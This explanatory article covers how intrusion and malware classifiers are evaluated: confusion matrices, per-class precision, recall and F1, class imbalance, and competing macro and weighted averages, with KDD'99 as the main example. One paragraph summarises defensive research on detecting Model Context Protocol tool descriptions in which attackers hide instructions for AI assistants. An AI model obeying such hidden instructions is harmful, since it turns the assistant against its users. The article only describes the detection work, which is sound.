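# Reporting classifier results in security machine learning: per-class scores, error counts and class imbalance

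## What intrusion and malware classifiers do, and how their errors are named

In computer security, a classifier is a program that assigns each event or file to a class, such as benign or malicious. Its developers train it on labelled examples, whose class is already known, then measure it on other labelled examples, called the test set. The two main uses are intrusion detection, which looks for unauthorized activity on computers and networks, and malware detection, which looks for harmful files. Researchers often sum up the result as accuracy, the share of test examples that the classifier put in the right class. Because attacks are rare, a classifier can miss nearly all of them and still score 99%. Researchers report other measures largely to show when this happens.

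### Inputs and outputs

Network monitoring produces packets, flows and logs, according to *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 public datasets. A log record is an entry that a firewall, server or operating system writes about an event. A flow summarizes one conversation between two machines. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) defines it as a set of packets that pass an observation point during a certain time and share common properties. The usual properties are the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports, and the transport protocol. Metering software reduces each flow to one row of statistics, such as its duration, its packet and byte counts, and the gaps between packets. The classifier receives that row and usually none of the content, so flow-based methods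 still work on encrypted traffic.

Most research on malware classifiers concerns static detection, in which the classifier judges a file without running it. *Trident* (2026) lists the usual inputs: a Windows program's headers, text strings, imported system functions and byte sequences. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) represents each Windows program as 2,568 numbers derived from such inputs. Its dataset covers more than 3.2 million files that first appeared between September 2023 and December 2024.

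From these inputs the model computes a score, and a rule turns the score into a label. *Jev-IDS* (Severo, Quincozes and Dias, 2026) describes an intrusion detector built around JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities for preset questions instead of free text. The detector's program sends JEV one flow at a time as a line of comma-separated values. JEV returns the probability that the flow is an attack, and a separate line of code labels the flow an attack if the probability is 0.5 or more. The value 0.5 is the decision threshold. An operator can raise it to 0.9 without changing the model, and will then get fewer alerts and different errors.

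With more than two classes, a typical model computes one score per class, and the decision rule picks the class with the highest score. For example, JEV-IDS also involves predicting a traffic category, and Joyce and colleagues trained a second model to assign malicious files to one of 2,358 malware families (groups of related programs). Researchers often run two-class and multi-class tasks on the same data. *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (2026) uses different metrics for its malicious-or-benign task and its 200-family task, because the family classes vary in size while the two-class test set is balanced.

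### Four outcomes and the scores built on them

In the two-class case, security researchers treat "malicious" as the positive class. Each test example falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is an attack that the classifier flags, and a false negative (FN) is an attack that it misses. A false positive (FP), or false alarm, is a benign example that the classifier flags, and a true negative (TN) is a benign example that it does not flag.

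Suppose a test set contains 1,000 flow records, of which 10 are attacks and 990 are benign. Classifier A labels every record benign. Classifier B flags 8 of the 10 attacks and also flags 20 benign records.

| | How to compute it | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | attacks flagged | 0 | 8 |
| False negatives | attacks missed | 10 | 2 |
| False positives | benign records flagged | 0 | 20 |
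| True negatives | benign records left alone | 990 | 970 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 99.0% | 97.8% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined (0/0) | 0.29 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0 | 0.02 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0 | 0.42 |

A has higher accuracy than B, although A is useless. B gets 8 more attacks right than A but 20 more benign records wrong, a net loss of 12 records in 1,000, or 1.2 percentage points. Accuracy gives a missed attack and a false alarm the same weight, and since 99% of the records are benign, it mostly measures how well the classifier handles benign traffic.

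Recall, which the security literature also calls the detection rate or true positive rate, is the share of real attacks that the classifier finds. Precision is the share of its alerts that are real attacks. B raises 28 alerts and 8 of them are attacks, so an analyst works through three or four alerts for each attack. Its false positive rate is only 2%, because that rate divides the 20 false alarms by the 990 benign records rather than by the 28 alerts. A paper that reports recall and the false positive rate but not precision can therefore make B look close to ready for use.

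F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR / (P + R), which is equivalent to the count formula in the table. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. For B, the ordinary average of precision and recall would be 0.54, but F1 is 0.42. In a pilot test of 300 flows, Severo and colleagues' detector had a precision of 0.941 and a recall of 0.790, which gives an F1 of 0.859. The recall is more informative here because it means the detector missed about one attack in five. F1 ignores true negatives and gives precision and recall equal weight, although a security team may not consider them equally important. A's F1 is 0 by the count formula even though its precision is undefined, and evaluation software commonly prints that undefined precision as 0.

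Experiments also show the gap between accuracy and recall. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) compares the best single model with four ways of combining several models, on 100,000 flows from CICIDS2017, a public intrusion dataset. All five methods had an accuracy of 0.995 or 0.996, but their average recall on the rare attack classes (botnet traffic, password guessing and web attacks) ranged from 0.563 to 0.752. The most accurate method had a rare-class recall of 0.684. On the same dataset, *Evaluating MCC for Low-Frequency Cyberattack Detection in Imbalanced Intrusion Detection Data* (2025) compares accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a score that uses all four counts, and finds that accuracy consistently overstates how well classifiers handle low-traffic attacks.

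Arp, Quiring and colleagues, in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, tested DREBIN, an Android malware detector, on 10,000 benign apps from the Google Play store and 1,000 malicious ones. When the malicious apps came from Chinese app stores, accuracy was 0.994 and recall was 0.964. When they also came from Google Play, accuracy fell to 0.980 and recall to 0.846, so the detector missed about 154 of every 1,000 malicious apps instead of about 36. The accuracy figures alone barely show this increase. Performance probably fell because the model had partly learned to tell the stores apart.

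When there are many classes, the four outcomes depend on which class is treated as positive. Suppose a classifier labels a botnet flow as a port scan (a search for open services on a machine). The flow is a false positive for the port scan class and a false negative for the botnet class. If the researchers merge all attacks into one class before they count, the same flow becomes a true positive, since the classifier did raise an alarm. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) counts the four outcomes for attack versus benign traffic and uses a separate averaged F1 for the many-class task. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but the merged recall can be much higher than the recall for a single attack class, so a paper has to state which one it gives.

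### Class imbalance

Class imbalance means that some classes have far more examples than others. The support of a class is the number of test examples that truly belong to it, and the base rate is the share of events that are malicious. In the invented example, the attack class has a support of 10, the benign class has a support of 990, and the base rate is 1%. The base rate in a test set can be very different from the base rate on a working network, and when it is, the same classifier's precision will differ too.

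Real test sets can have fewer examples of a class than the invented one. In *ST-GAT*, Parkar, Pandey and colleagues (2026) evaluated an intrusion detector on 1,855 test examples, each a window of 20 consecutive flows. Of these, 1,367 were benign. The two smallest attack classes, both attempts to overload a web server, had 9 and 3 windows. With a support of 3, one missed window lowers the recall for that class by 33 percentage points. Malware families are similarly uneven in size. Joyce and colleagues counted 6,787 families in the training and test sets of EMBER2024. Twelve of them, each with more than 10,000 files, made up 34% of all the malicious files, while 3,124 families had five files or fewer.

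Much of this imbalance comes from the networks themselves, where most traffic is ordinary use. *nCMD* (2026) describes extreme imbalance as intrinsic to operational networks and not an artifact of datasets. Attacks add to the imbalance because some make far more connections than others. UCI's *Intrusion Detector Learning*, the task description for a 1999 data-mining contest, explains that denial-of-service attacks (floods meant to make a machine unavailable) and probing attacks involve many connections in a very short time. An attack in which an outsider gains access to a machine, or a user gains administrator rights, normally involves a single connection. A dataset with one row per connection may therefore hold thousands of rows for one flood and one row for one break-in, even if the two are equally common as incidents. Goldschmidt and Chudá describe an extreme case, a dataset from a university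 cyber-wargaming course in which 99.9999% of the malicious traffic was reconnaissance and discovery.

Those single-connection attacks are often the ones a defender most needs to catch. They fall into two classes in the contest data: remote-to-local (R2L), in which an outsider gains access to a local account, and user-to-root (U2R), in which someone with an ordinary account gains full control of the machine. The University of New Brunswick (UNB), which published a cleaned version of the data, calls these infrequent records "usually more harmful to networks". There are exceptions, since a flood that takes a hospital offline does more damage than a break-in to an unused guest account. But people notice a flood when the service stops, while a successful break-in may go unnoticed for as long as the detector misses it. Goldschmidt and Chudá add that intrusion detection cannot simply trade one kind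 of error for the other, because one missed attack may have dire consequences and even a low false alarm rate produces many alarms.

Class imbalance also harms training. A model trained to make as few errors as possible can ignore a class with a handful of examples and make only a few more errors, for the same reason that classifier A scores 99%. Parkar and colleagues dealt with this by weighting each training error in inverse proportion to the size of its class. This correction changes the model but adds no test examples, so the results for a rare class still rest on just as few examples.

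The people who build a test set partly choose its base rate. Joyce and colleagues collected equal numbers of malicious and benign files for every week. In TII-SSRC-23, one of the intrusion datasets that Goldschmidt and Chudá surveyed, only about 1,300 of 8.7 million flows are benign, so a program that labelled every flow malicious would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

### The datasets that recur

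Four public datasets recur in this literature. KDD'99, the data for the 1999 contest, has about five million training records and two million test records of connections on a simulated US Air Force network, each labelled "normal" or with the name of one attack type. NSL-KDD is the version that UNB released after Tavallaee, Lu and colleagues identified the huge number of redundant records as the first important deficiency of KDD'99. CICIDS2017 contains five days of traffic from July 2017. Software imitated 25 users while the researchers ran attacks on a schedule, according to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's page *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)*. DS2OS comes from a simulation of four sites with connected devices, such as thermostats and door locks, that read and write each other's values. *An IoT Architecture Leveraging Digital Twins* (2023) lists seven kinds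 of attack or fault in it, and most of the anomalies are denial of service, according to *Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection in IoT Security* (2021).

All four are laboratory data. Researchers prefer a laboratory because captures from working networks contain private information, and because whoever launches an attack knows which flows to label as malicious. Of the 89 datasets in Goldschmidt and Chudá's survey, 71% use only emulated normal traffic and 17% use only real normal traffic. The size of an attack class in laboratory data therefore depends heavily on the experimenters' timetable. In CICIDS2017, the SQL injection attack, which smuggles database commands into a web form, ran for two minutes on the Thursday morning, while port scans ran on and off for an hour and a half on the Friday afternoon. The support of those classes does not show how often a company would meet either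 attack. The datasets also have other faults, including wrong labels.

Researchers still use these old datasets. Goldschmidt and Chudá looked at 45 intrusion detection papers from leading security conferences between 2020 and 2023 and found CICIDS2017 in 29% of them, NSL-KDD in three papers and KDD'99 in one. Severo and colleagues used NSL-KDD for their pilot test in October 2026.

### The parts of a results report

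A results report that would let a reader catch classifier A, or a subtler version of it, contains the following parts:

1. The confusion matrix, a table of counts with the true classes as rows and the predicted classes as columns.
2. Precision, recall and F1 for each class, with its support, next to any average.
3. Precision at the base rate expected in deployment.
4. The decision threshold, with the recall and false positive rate it produces, and any curves or single-number scores that cover other thresholds.
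5. The uncertainty of each score, above all for classes with little support.
6. The scores of baselines, meaning simpler or existing methods run on the same test data.
7. A description of the test data: where they came from, how the researchers split them from the training data, and what is wrong with them.

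## The confusion matrix: how many errors, and of which kind

In a confusion matrix with true classes as rows and predicted classes as columns, the correct predictions lie on the diagonal. Readers can compute every score from the matrix, but they often cannot recover the matrix from the scores alone. Fazekas and Kovács (2023) observe in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* that researchers rarely print the matrix and usually condense it into a few scores.

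### The winning entry in the KDD'99 contest

Bernhard Pfahringer of the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence won the KDD'99 contest against 23 other entries. *Results of the KDD'99 Classifier Learning Contest* (Elkan, 1999) gives the winning entry's confusion matrix for 311,029 test connections. DoS stands for denial of service. The totals are sums of Elkan's cells.

| True class | Predicted normal | Predicted probe | Predicted DoS | Predicted U2R | Predicted R2L | Total | Recall |
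|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60,262 | 243 | 78 | 4 | 6 | 60,593 | 99.5% |
| Probe | 511 | 3,471 | 184 | 0 | 0 | 4,166 | 83.3% |
| DoS | 5,299 | 1,328 | 223,226 | 0 | 0 | 229,853 | 97.1% |
| U2R | 168 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 228 | 13.2% |
| R2L | 14,527 | 294 | 0 | 8 | 1,360 | 16,189 | 8.4% |
| Total | 80,767 | 5,356 | 223,488 | 42 | 1,376 | 311,029 | |
| Precision | 74.6% | 64.8% | 99.9% | 71.4% | 98.8% | | |

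The classifier flagged only 331 of 60,593 normal connections, most of them as probes. It recognized about five in six probes and labeled 511 as normal. It also labeled 5,299 DoS connections as normal, a large count but only 2.3% of that class.

In the last two rows, by contrast, the classifier missed most of the attacks. Of 228 user-to-root (U2R) attacks, it called 168 normal and recognized 30. Of 16,189 remote-to-local (R2L) attacks, it called 14,527 normal and recognized 1,360. When it predicted R2L, it was right 98.8% of the time, but it recognized only one R2L attack in twelve.

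The diagonal adds up to 288,349 of 311,029 records, so the accuracy is 92.7%. If the classifier had misclassified every U2R and R2L attack, its accuracy would still have been 92.3%.

Pfahringer's entry did well by the standards of the contest. Elkan called its R2L result impressive because R2L made up 0.23% of the training examples and 5.20% of the test examples. The test data also contained 14 attack types that were not in the training data. According to UCI, unlike floods and scans, R2L and U2R attacks are contained in the data portions of packets and don't produce frequent sequences of connections that a program could learn from.

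### Two classes instead of five

Many papers report only whether a detector raised an alarm. Adding together the four attack rows of the matrix, and then the four attack columns, gives that result.

| | Flagged as some attack | Called normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 229,931 | 20,505 | 250,436 |
| Normal | 331 | 60,262 | 60,593 |

Recall on the test set as a whole is now 91.8%, and the false positive rate is 0.55%. But DoS connections make up 91.8% of the attacks, so a detector that flagged every DoS connection and no other attack would have the same recall. The two-class recall therefore measures little besides how well the detector finds DoS connections, and it would barely change if the detector could no longer find any break-ins.

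An easy remedy that keeps the two-class question is to leave the true classes as separate rows and merge only the columns. The winning entry flagged 97.7% of the DoS connections as some kind of attack, 87.7% of the probes, 26.3% of the U2R attacks and 10.3% of the R2L attacks. This also works for a detector that only outputs "attack" or "benign", as long as the test data are labeled with the attack types.

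A 2026 paper shows that such splits are still needed. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* trained a two-class detector based on decision trees on the Monday-to-Thursday traffic of CICIDS2017 and tested it on a sample of the Friday traffic. The detector flagged 18.2% of 18,888 distributed denial-of-service flows, 0.1% of 18,480 port scans and none of 329 botnet flows. The training days contained no botnet traffic. The false positive rate was 0.03%, but the detector raised few false alarms because it labelled nearly all unfamiliar traffic as benign.

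### Missed attacks and mislabelled attacks

The winning entry made 22,680 errors of three kinds. It called 20,505 attacks normal, gave 1,844 attacks the wrong attack label, and flagged 331 normal connections as attacks. Five-class accuracy counts all three kinds equally. Two-class recall doesn't count the wrong attack labels as errors, which is the usual convention. For example, *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) counts every non-benign prediction as a detection when computing attack recall.

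Most of the 1,844 wrong labels do little harm, because 1,328 of them are DoS connections that the classifier called probes, and an analyst who investigates a supposed scan and finds a flood loses little time. The 20 U2R attacks labelled as probes are more worrying. Scans are common and often harmless, so a team that gives them low priority may leave the alert unread while an intruder controls the machine. The harm from a wrong label depends on how the people who receive it respond, and a results report can help only by counting these errors separately from missed attacks.

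The contest organizers' cost table weighted errors by kind, with 4 points for calling an R2L attack normal and 2 points for giving it the wrong attack label. For a U2R attack the weights were 3 and 2, and for a DoS connection they were 2 if the classifier called it normal and 1 if it called it a probe. The winning entry's errors totalled 72,500 points, or 0.2331 per connection, the score Elkan lists. The R2L row accounts for 58,712 of those points, or 81%, although R2L attacks were about 5% of the test connections. The weights are a judgement, and another organization would choose others. It can apply its own weights if the full matrix is reported, but not if only the average cost is.

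### Counts and shares

The two failed classes have similar recalls, 13.2% and 8.4%, but very different error counts, 198 and 14,829. The 198 errors would barely change any total, while the 14,829 make up 65% of all the classifier's errors. Counts also show how many examples a percentage is based on, which matters for a class as small as U2R.

The matrix counts records, however, and one incident can produce many records. A detector that flags 97.7% of the DoS connections has almost certainly detected the floods, so the 5,299 it passed as normal may not matter, while a single missed R2L connection can be a missed break-in. Repeated records inflate the counts further. Elkan found only 77,291 distinct records among the 311,029 in the test set.

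Researchers often print a row-normalized matrix, with each cell divided by its row total. If a figure colours the KDD'99 cells by count, the DoS cell, with 223,226 connections, hides the differences among the other cells. After normalization, the diagonal shows the recall of each class, and the failure on R2L is easy to see.

Dividing each row by its total discards the class sizes, which a reader needs to calculate the overall attack recall. That recall is a weighted average, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + ..., where rᵢ is the share of attack class i that the detector flags and wᵢ is that class's share of all attacks. When the weights are unknown, R can lie anywhere between the lowest and the highest rᵢ. For the winning KDD'99 entry, that range is 10.3% to 97.7%. Equal weights for the four classes would give 55.5%, but the true recall is 91.8%. Precision also requires the class sizes, because it combines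 counts from different rows.

A confusion matrix can easily show both the row share and the raw count in every cell, as the entropy paper's matrices do, so a reader can see the pattern of errors and check the arithmetic in the same figure.

### Recovering counts from published scores

When a paper gives scores but no matrix, a reader can sometimes rebuild the counts. For two classes the steps are:

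1. Find the number of attacks, P, and of benign examples, N, in the test set.
2. Multiply recall by P to get the true positives. The remaining attacks are the false negatives.
3. Compute the false positives as TP × (1 − precision) / precision. If the paper gives the false positive rate, multiply that by N instead.
4. Subtract the false positives from N to get the true negatives.
5. Compute a score that the steps have not used, such as accuracy, and compare it with the printed one.

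Rounding limits how precisely error counts can be recovered from published rates. *Attention-enhanced deep learning model for MQTT intrusion detection* describes a detector for networked medical devices and gives both the counts and the rounded rates, so the two can be compared. The detector missed 268 of 63,715 attacks (a false-negative rate of 0.42%) and flagged 340 of 37,607 benign examples (a false-positive rate of 0.90%). From the rates and class sizes alone, the missed attacks could number anything from 265 to 270 and the false alarms from 337 to 340, which is close enough for most purposes.

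Scores rounded to two decimal places would have given much less information about the errors. The same counts would give a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.99. With 63,715 attacks, that recall is compatible with 0 to 318 missed attacks, and that precision with 319 to 970 false alarms.

When the number of correct classifications is calculated from a rounded recall, its uncertainty is roughly the class's support multiplied by the width of the rounding interval, so counts are easiest to recover for the smallest classes. A U2R recall of 13.2% on 228 attacks can only mean that 30 were classified correctly, while a recall of 97.1% on the much larger DoS class fits 230 different counts.

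Fazekas and Kovács turned this reasoning into a strict test. For every possible number of true positives, their program finds the whole numbers of true negatives that would produce all the printed scores, allowing for rounding. In one of their examples, with 1,000 positives, 6,000 negatives and three scores given to four decimals, there are two solutions: 743 true positives with either 4,031 or 4,032 true negatives. Changing the accuracy by 0.001 leaves no solution, which means that either the printed scores or the assumed test set must be wrong, though the test cannot show which.

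Sometimes a paper does not even state the class sizes. Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, point out that precision, recall and the false positive rate together still fix the matrix. They do so up to its overall size, because the ratio of attacks to benign examples equals

(false positive rate × precision) / (recall × (1 − precision)).

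With unrounded values from the two-class KDD'99 table, the formula gives the correct ratio of 4.13 attacks per normal connection. If the precision of 99.86% is rounded to 99.9%, the ratio can be anything from about 4 to about 12, because the formula divides by the small difference between precision and 1.

With more than two classes, per-class scores don't determine the whole confusion matrix. Precision, recall and support for every class determine only the diagonal and the row and column totals. In a five-class matrix, the other 20 cells have to satisfy nine independent totals, which leaves 11 cells free to vary. Even without rounding, the KDD'99 per-class scores would determine that 20,505 attacks were classified as normal, but not how many of those were R2L attacks. That number could be anywhere from 12,985 to 14,829.

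In cross-validation, researchers split the data into several parts (folds), test on each in turn, and often publish the mean of the scores. In a five-fold example by Fazekas and Kovács, the mean precision is 0.7606, but the precision from the pooled counts is 0.7465, so applying the steps above to the mean would give counts that no experiment produced. Their test for averaged scores covers accuracy, recall, recall for the negative class, and the mean of those two recalls, but not precision or F1. For scores that come straight from one matrix, their software handles 20 measures, and according to *mlscorecheck* (2023) it also accepts results with more than two classes.

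Such checks find mistakes. Shepperd and colleagues looked at 2,456 results from 49 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. About a third came with too little information to rebuild a matrix. Another 262, or 10.7%, were inconsistent, for example because the recomputed scores did not match the printed ones. An inconsistency could be caused by something as small as a typing error. The papers were a convenience sample from outside security, so the percentages do not carry over to intrusion detection.

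### Reconstructing the results of quantum intrusion detectors

In October 2026, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues tried to reconstruct the false positive rate and attack recall of each published security detector based on quantum machine learning, in which part of the model runs on a quantum computer or a simulation of one. They wanted both rates at the same operating point, along with the counts used to calculate them.

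The researchers began with the 25 articles that an earlier survey had selected. They excluded two that used no quantum component and two whose eligibility remained unclear, which left 21. They could consult the methods of 15. Only five articles yielded usable operating points. Of the 24 points, 19 came from complete matrices, one from a partly complete matrix and four from row-normalized ones. Ten of the complete matrices belong to a single article that describes them as training results, so even a full set of counts may reveal little about performance on new traffic.

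The other ten articles whose methods the researchers consulted failed for several reasons. Some gave only F1, some did not identify the class counts, and some did not make clear which label meant attack or which axis held the true classes. In one case the researchers could not retrieve the images of the matrices. The fair count is five out of 15, which excludes the six unread articles because their contents are unknown, and it applies only to this small group of papers. An AI assistant did much of the extraction, and the researchers validated it, but there was no second, independent human extraction.

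The confusion matrix in Kim and Madhavi's *Quantum intrusion detection system using outlier analysis* (2024) has a complete benign row but doubtful attack rows. The benign row contains 5,988 correct decisions and 12 false alarms, which add up to 6,000. The false positive rate depends only on this row, so it is 0.2%. The attack rows should add up to 4,000 but total only 3,985, including eight attacks that the detector classified as normal.

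If these eight are all the missed attacks, recall is 3,992 / 4,000, or 99.8%. If the detector also missed all 15 unaccounted cases, it missed 23 attacks and recall is 99.425%. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues report the whole range rather than assume an outcome for the 15 cases. The two recall figures differ by only 0.375 percentage points, but the lower one means almost three times as many missed attacks. Both figures assume that the 4,000 attacks declared in one table are the ones counted in another.

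The four row-normalized matrices come from an article by Kalinin and Krundyshev. They omit the class sizes, which has the same effect as worked out above for KDD'99. The benign row still gives the false positive rate, to within rounding, so 21% for a convolutional neural network means between 20.5% and 21.5%. We can only place overall attack recall between 90% and 100%, before allowing for rounding, because the share of attacks detected varied by type and the number of attacks of each type is unknown.

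Fernández-Barrios and colleagues refused on principle to infer missing counts from rounded accuracy, precision and recall. Fazekas and Kovács are less strict and use the same scores to find every matrix that could fit. The two positions are compatible if readers who recover counts report all the solutions. Picking the most plausible matrix and treating it as data would be a mistake, because the printed scores may be wrong. In the article with the ten training matrices, the precision column matches the recall calculated from its labelled matrices, and the recall column matches the precision, so the labels are reversed in either the columns or the matrices.

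## Precision, recall and F1 for each class, and what averages hide

The confusion matrix of the winning KDD'99 entry gives the precision and recall of each class. F1 is twice the diagonal cell divided by the sum of its row and column totals, so for R2L it is 2 × 1,360 / (16,189 + 1,376) = 0.15.

| Class | Support | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60,593 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
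| Probe | 4,166 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| DoS | 229,853 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| U2R | 228 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| R2L | 16,189 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

### Why a class needs both precision and recall

A program can easily score high on precision or recall alone. One that labelled all 311,029 test connections R2L would have a recall of 1 for that class and a precision of 0.05, because about 5% of the connections are R2L. One that labelled only the likeliest connection R2L would probably have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.00006. The winning entry is closer to the second program, since its R2L labels were almost always right but it missed most R2L attacks.

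F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, but it does not show which. A classifier with a precision of 0.08 and a recall of 0.99 would also have an F1 of 0.15. It would find almost every R2L attack but raise about eleven false alarms for each one it found. A security team would have to handle these two classifiers in opposite ways, so a results table needs columns for precision, recall and F1.

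Some papers report only precision or only recall. *IntrusionX* (Farabi, Shad and Khandaker, 2025) describes a neural network for NSL-KDD and states in the abstract that its recall is 71% for U2R and 93% for R2L. The paper says only that precision on these classes "was lower". It argues that a missed attack often does more harm than a false alarm, which is reasonable, but readers can't judge the trade-off without the precision figures. The official NSL-KDD test set has 200 U2R records out of 22,542. A detector with 71% recall finds 142 of them. If it also labels 1% of the other records as U2R, its precision is 39%. If it mislabels 5% of them, its precision is 11%.

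### Micro, weighted and macro averages

Researchers comparing many classifiers usually want one number per classifier, so they average over the classes. Let K be the number of classes, nᵢ the support of class i, and N the number of test examples.

- Micro F1 pools the counts of all classes first: 2ΣTPᵢ / (2ΣTPᵢ + ΣFPᵢ + ΣFNᵢ).
- Weighted F1 is Σ (nᵢ / N) × F1ᵢ, so each class counts in proportion to its support.
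- Macro F1 is (1 / K) × Σ F1ᵢ, so each class counts equally.

The same three ways of averaging work for precision and recall. On the KDD'99 matrix they give:

| Average | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Weighted | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Macro | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Micro-averaged precision, recall and F1 all equal the accuracy, 288,349 / 311,029, because each of the 22,680 errors is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another. Reporting micro F1 alongside accuracy therefore adds no information. The equality fails if the researchers leave a class out of the sum. Over the four attack classes alone, micro F1 is 0.95.

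Weighted recall also equals accuracy. Multiplying a class's recall, TPᵢ / nᵢ, by its weight, nᵢ / N, gives TPᵢ / N, and summing over all classes gives the accuracy. This identity is useful for checking papers. Farabi and colleagues report recall above 90% for normal, DoS and probe records, 93% for R2L and 71% for U2R, but a five-class accuracy of 87%. The accuracy could be that low only if U2R made up at least about 16% of the test records. It makes up less than 1% of NSL-KDD, so at least one of the printed figures must be wrong.

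Weighted F1 in the table is lower than both weighted precision and weighted recall. This is not a mistake, because weighted F1 is the average of the per-class F1 scores, not the F1 calculated from weighted precision and weighted recall. The documentation for *sklearn.metrics.f1_score*, the F1 function in the Python library scikit-learn, warns that this can happen.

DoS connections contribute 0.73 of the winner's weighted F1 of 0.91. U2R contributes 0.0002, and detecting U2R perfectly would add less than 0.001. Elkan also printed the matrix of another contest entry, which gave each connection the label of the most similar training example. That entry recognized 95 R2L attacks and 8 U2R attacks, while the winner recognized 1,360 and 30. Its weighted F1 is still 0.90, close to the winner's 0.91. The difference in macro F1 is larger, at 0.54 against 0.59, but even that gap looks small when the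 winner recognized about fourteen times as many R2L attacks.

### Two formulas for macro F1

Some researchers compute macro F1 differently, by averaging the precisions and the recalls across classes and taking the harmonic mean of the two averages. For the winning entry this gives 2 × 0.82 × 0.60 / (0.82 + 0.60) = 0.69, ten points higher than the 0.59 in the table, which comes from the same matrix.

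*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) compares the two formulas for macro F1. "Averaged F1" is the mean of the per-class F1 scores, and "F1 of averages" is the F1 computed from mean precision and mean recall. The F1 of averages is always at least as high, and the two are equal only if precision equals recall in every class. The gap can approach 0.5 when the number of classes is even, and its limit is slightly lower when the number is odd (0.48 for five classes).

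The gap arises because the F1 of averages combines the precision of each class with the recall of all the others. R2L has a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.08, but in the F1 of averages, that 0.99 also multiplies the 0.99 recall of normal connections, which has nothing to do with finding R2L attacks. The F1 of averages therefore raises scores most for classifiers that predict some classes too rarely and others too often, as classifiers trained on imbalanced data often do.

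An extreme example from Opitz and Burst can be put in security terms. Suppose a test set has 100 benign records and 10,100 attacks, and a detector labels all the benign records correctly but calls 10,000 of the attacks benign. F1 is 0.02 for both classes, so averaged F1 is 0.02, but the F1 of averages is 0.50.

The choice of formula can also change which classifier looks better. In Opitz and Burst's simulations with random classifiers on data split 95% to 5%, averaged F1 and the F1 of averages had a rank correlation of only 0.69. On the KDD'99 data, the winner leads the nearest-neighbour entry by 0.05 in averaged F1 but by only 0.02 in the F1 of averages. Opitz and Burst recommend averaged F1 and ask researchers to at least state which formula they used.

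*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) reviewed 42 overview papers from SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing contests, and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for their metric. One team reported training and validating its system with one definition of macro F1, not knowing that the organizers were scoring with a different one. These contests are outside security, but security papers use the same software and vocabulary.

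### The dispute over weighted F1

Many security researchers choose weighted F1 because their data are imbalanced. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *GTCN-G*, call accuracy unreliable on such data and report weighted F1 for their intrusion detector because it "accounts for label imbalance". Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks*, choose weighted averages for the same reason and call them similar to macro averages.

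The phrase may come from scikit-learn, whose documentation says the weighted option alters the macro average "to account for label imbalance", while the macro option does not take imbalance into account. Weighted averaging was the default in an older release, documented in scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.f1_score*. The wording is correct in the sense that the weights follow the class sizes. But researchers who worry about imbalance usually want to keep the large classes from dominating the average, and weighting by support gives those classes more influence.

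Mattsson and colleagues' results show how much the two averages can differ in meaning. They built classifiers for the descriptions of tools that AI assistants can call through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside software. Attackers can hide instructions in these descriptions. The test set had 94 benign descriptions and 48 malicious ones, spread over ten attack types. A recurrent neural network had a weighted F1 of 0.756. It labelled all 94 benign descriptions correctly and had an accuracy of 76.06%, or 108 of 142, so it gave only 14 of the 48 attacks (29%) the right type. The same arithmetic gives 32 of 48 for a fine-tuned language model with a weighted F1 of 0.883. The recurrent network flagged every attack as malicious, so its errors were wrong attack types and not missed attacks, but the purpose of the eleven-class test was to identify the type.

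Divekar, Parekh and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking datasets for Anomaly-based Network Intrusion Detection*, chose weighted F1 to avoid the "accuracy paradox", meaning high accuracy despite failure on the minority classes. They trained six simple models on KDD'99. Five had a weighted F1 between 89 and 91 out of 100, but their F1 on the minority classes was at most 8 for R2L and at most 4 for U2R. The sixth, a naive Bayes classifier, had a weighted F1 of only 39 but the best R2L score, 18. Divekar and colleagues concluded that accuracy and "even Weighted F1-Scores" had obscured the difference between classes.

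Opitz also found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1, which he placed next to accuracy on a spectrum of common metrics from micro to macro. He proved that weighted F1 can rise when a classifier makes an additional error, which accuracy can never do. Suppose a test set has ten records each of classes A, B and C, and a classifier gets every A right but always confuses B with C. Its accuracy and weighted F1 are both 0.333. If an eleventh A record is added and the classifier mislabels it as B, accuracy falls to 0.323, but weighted F1 rises to 0.338 because class A, with its high F1, now has more weight.

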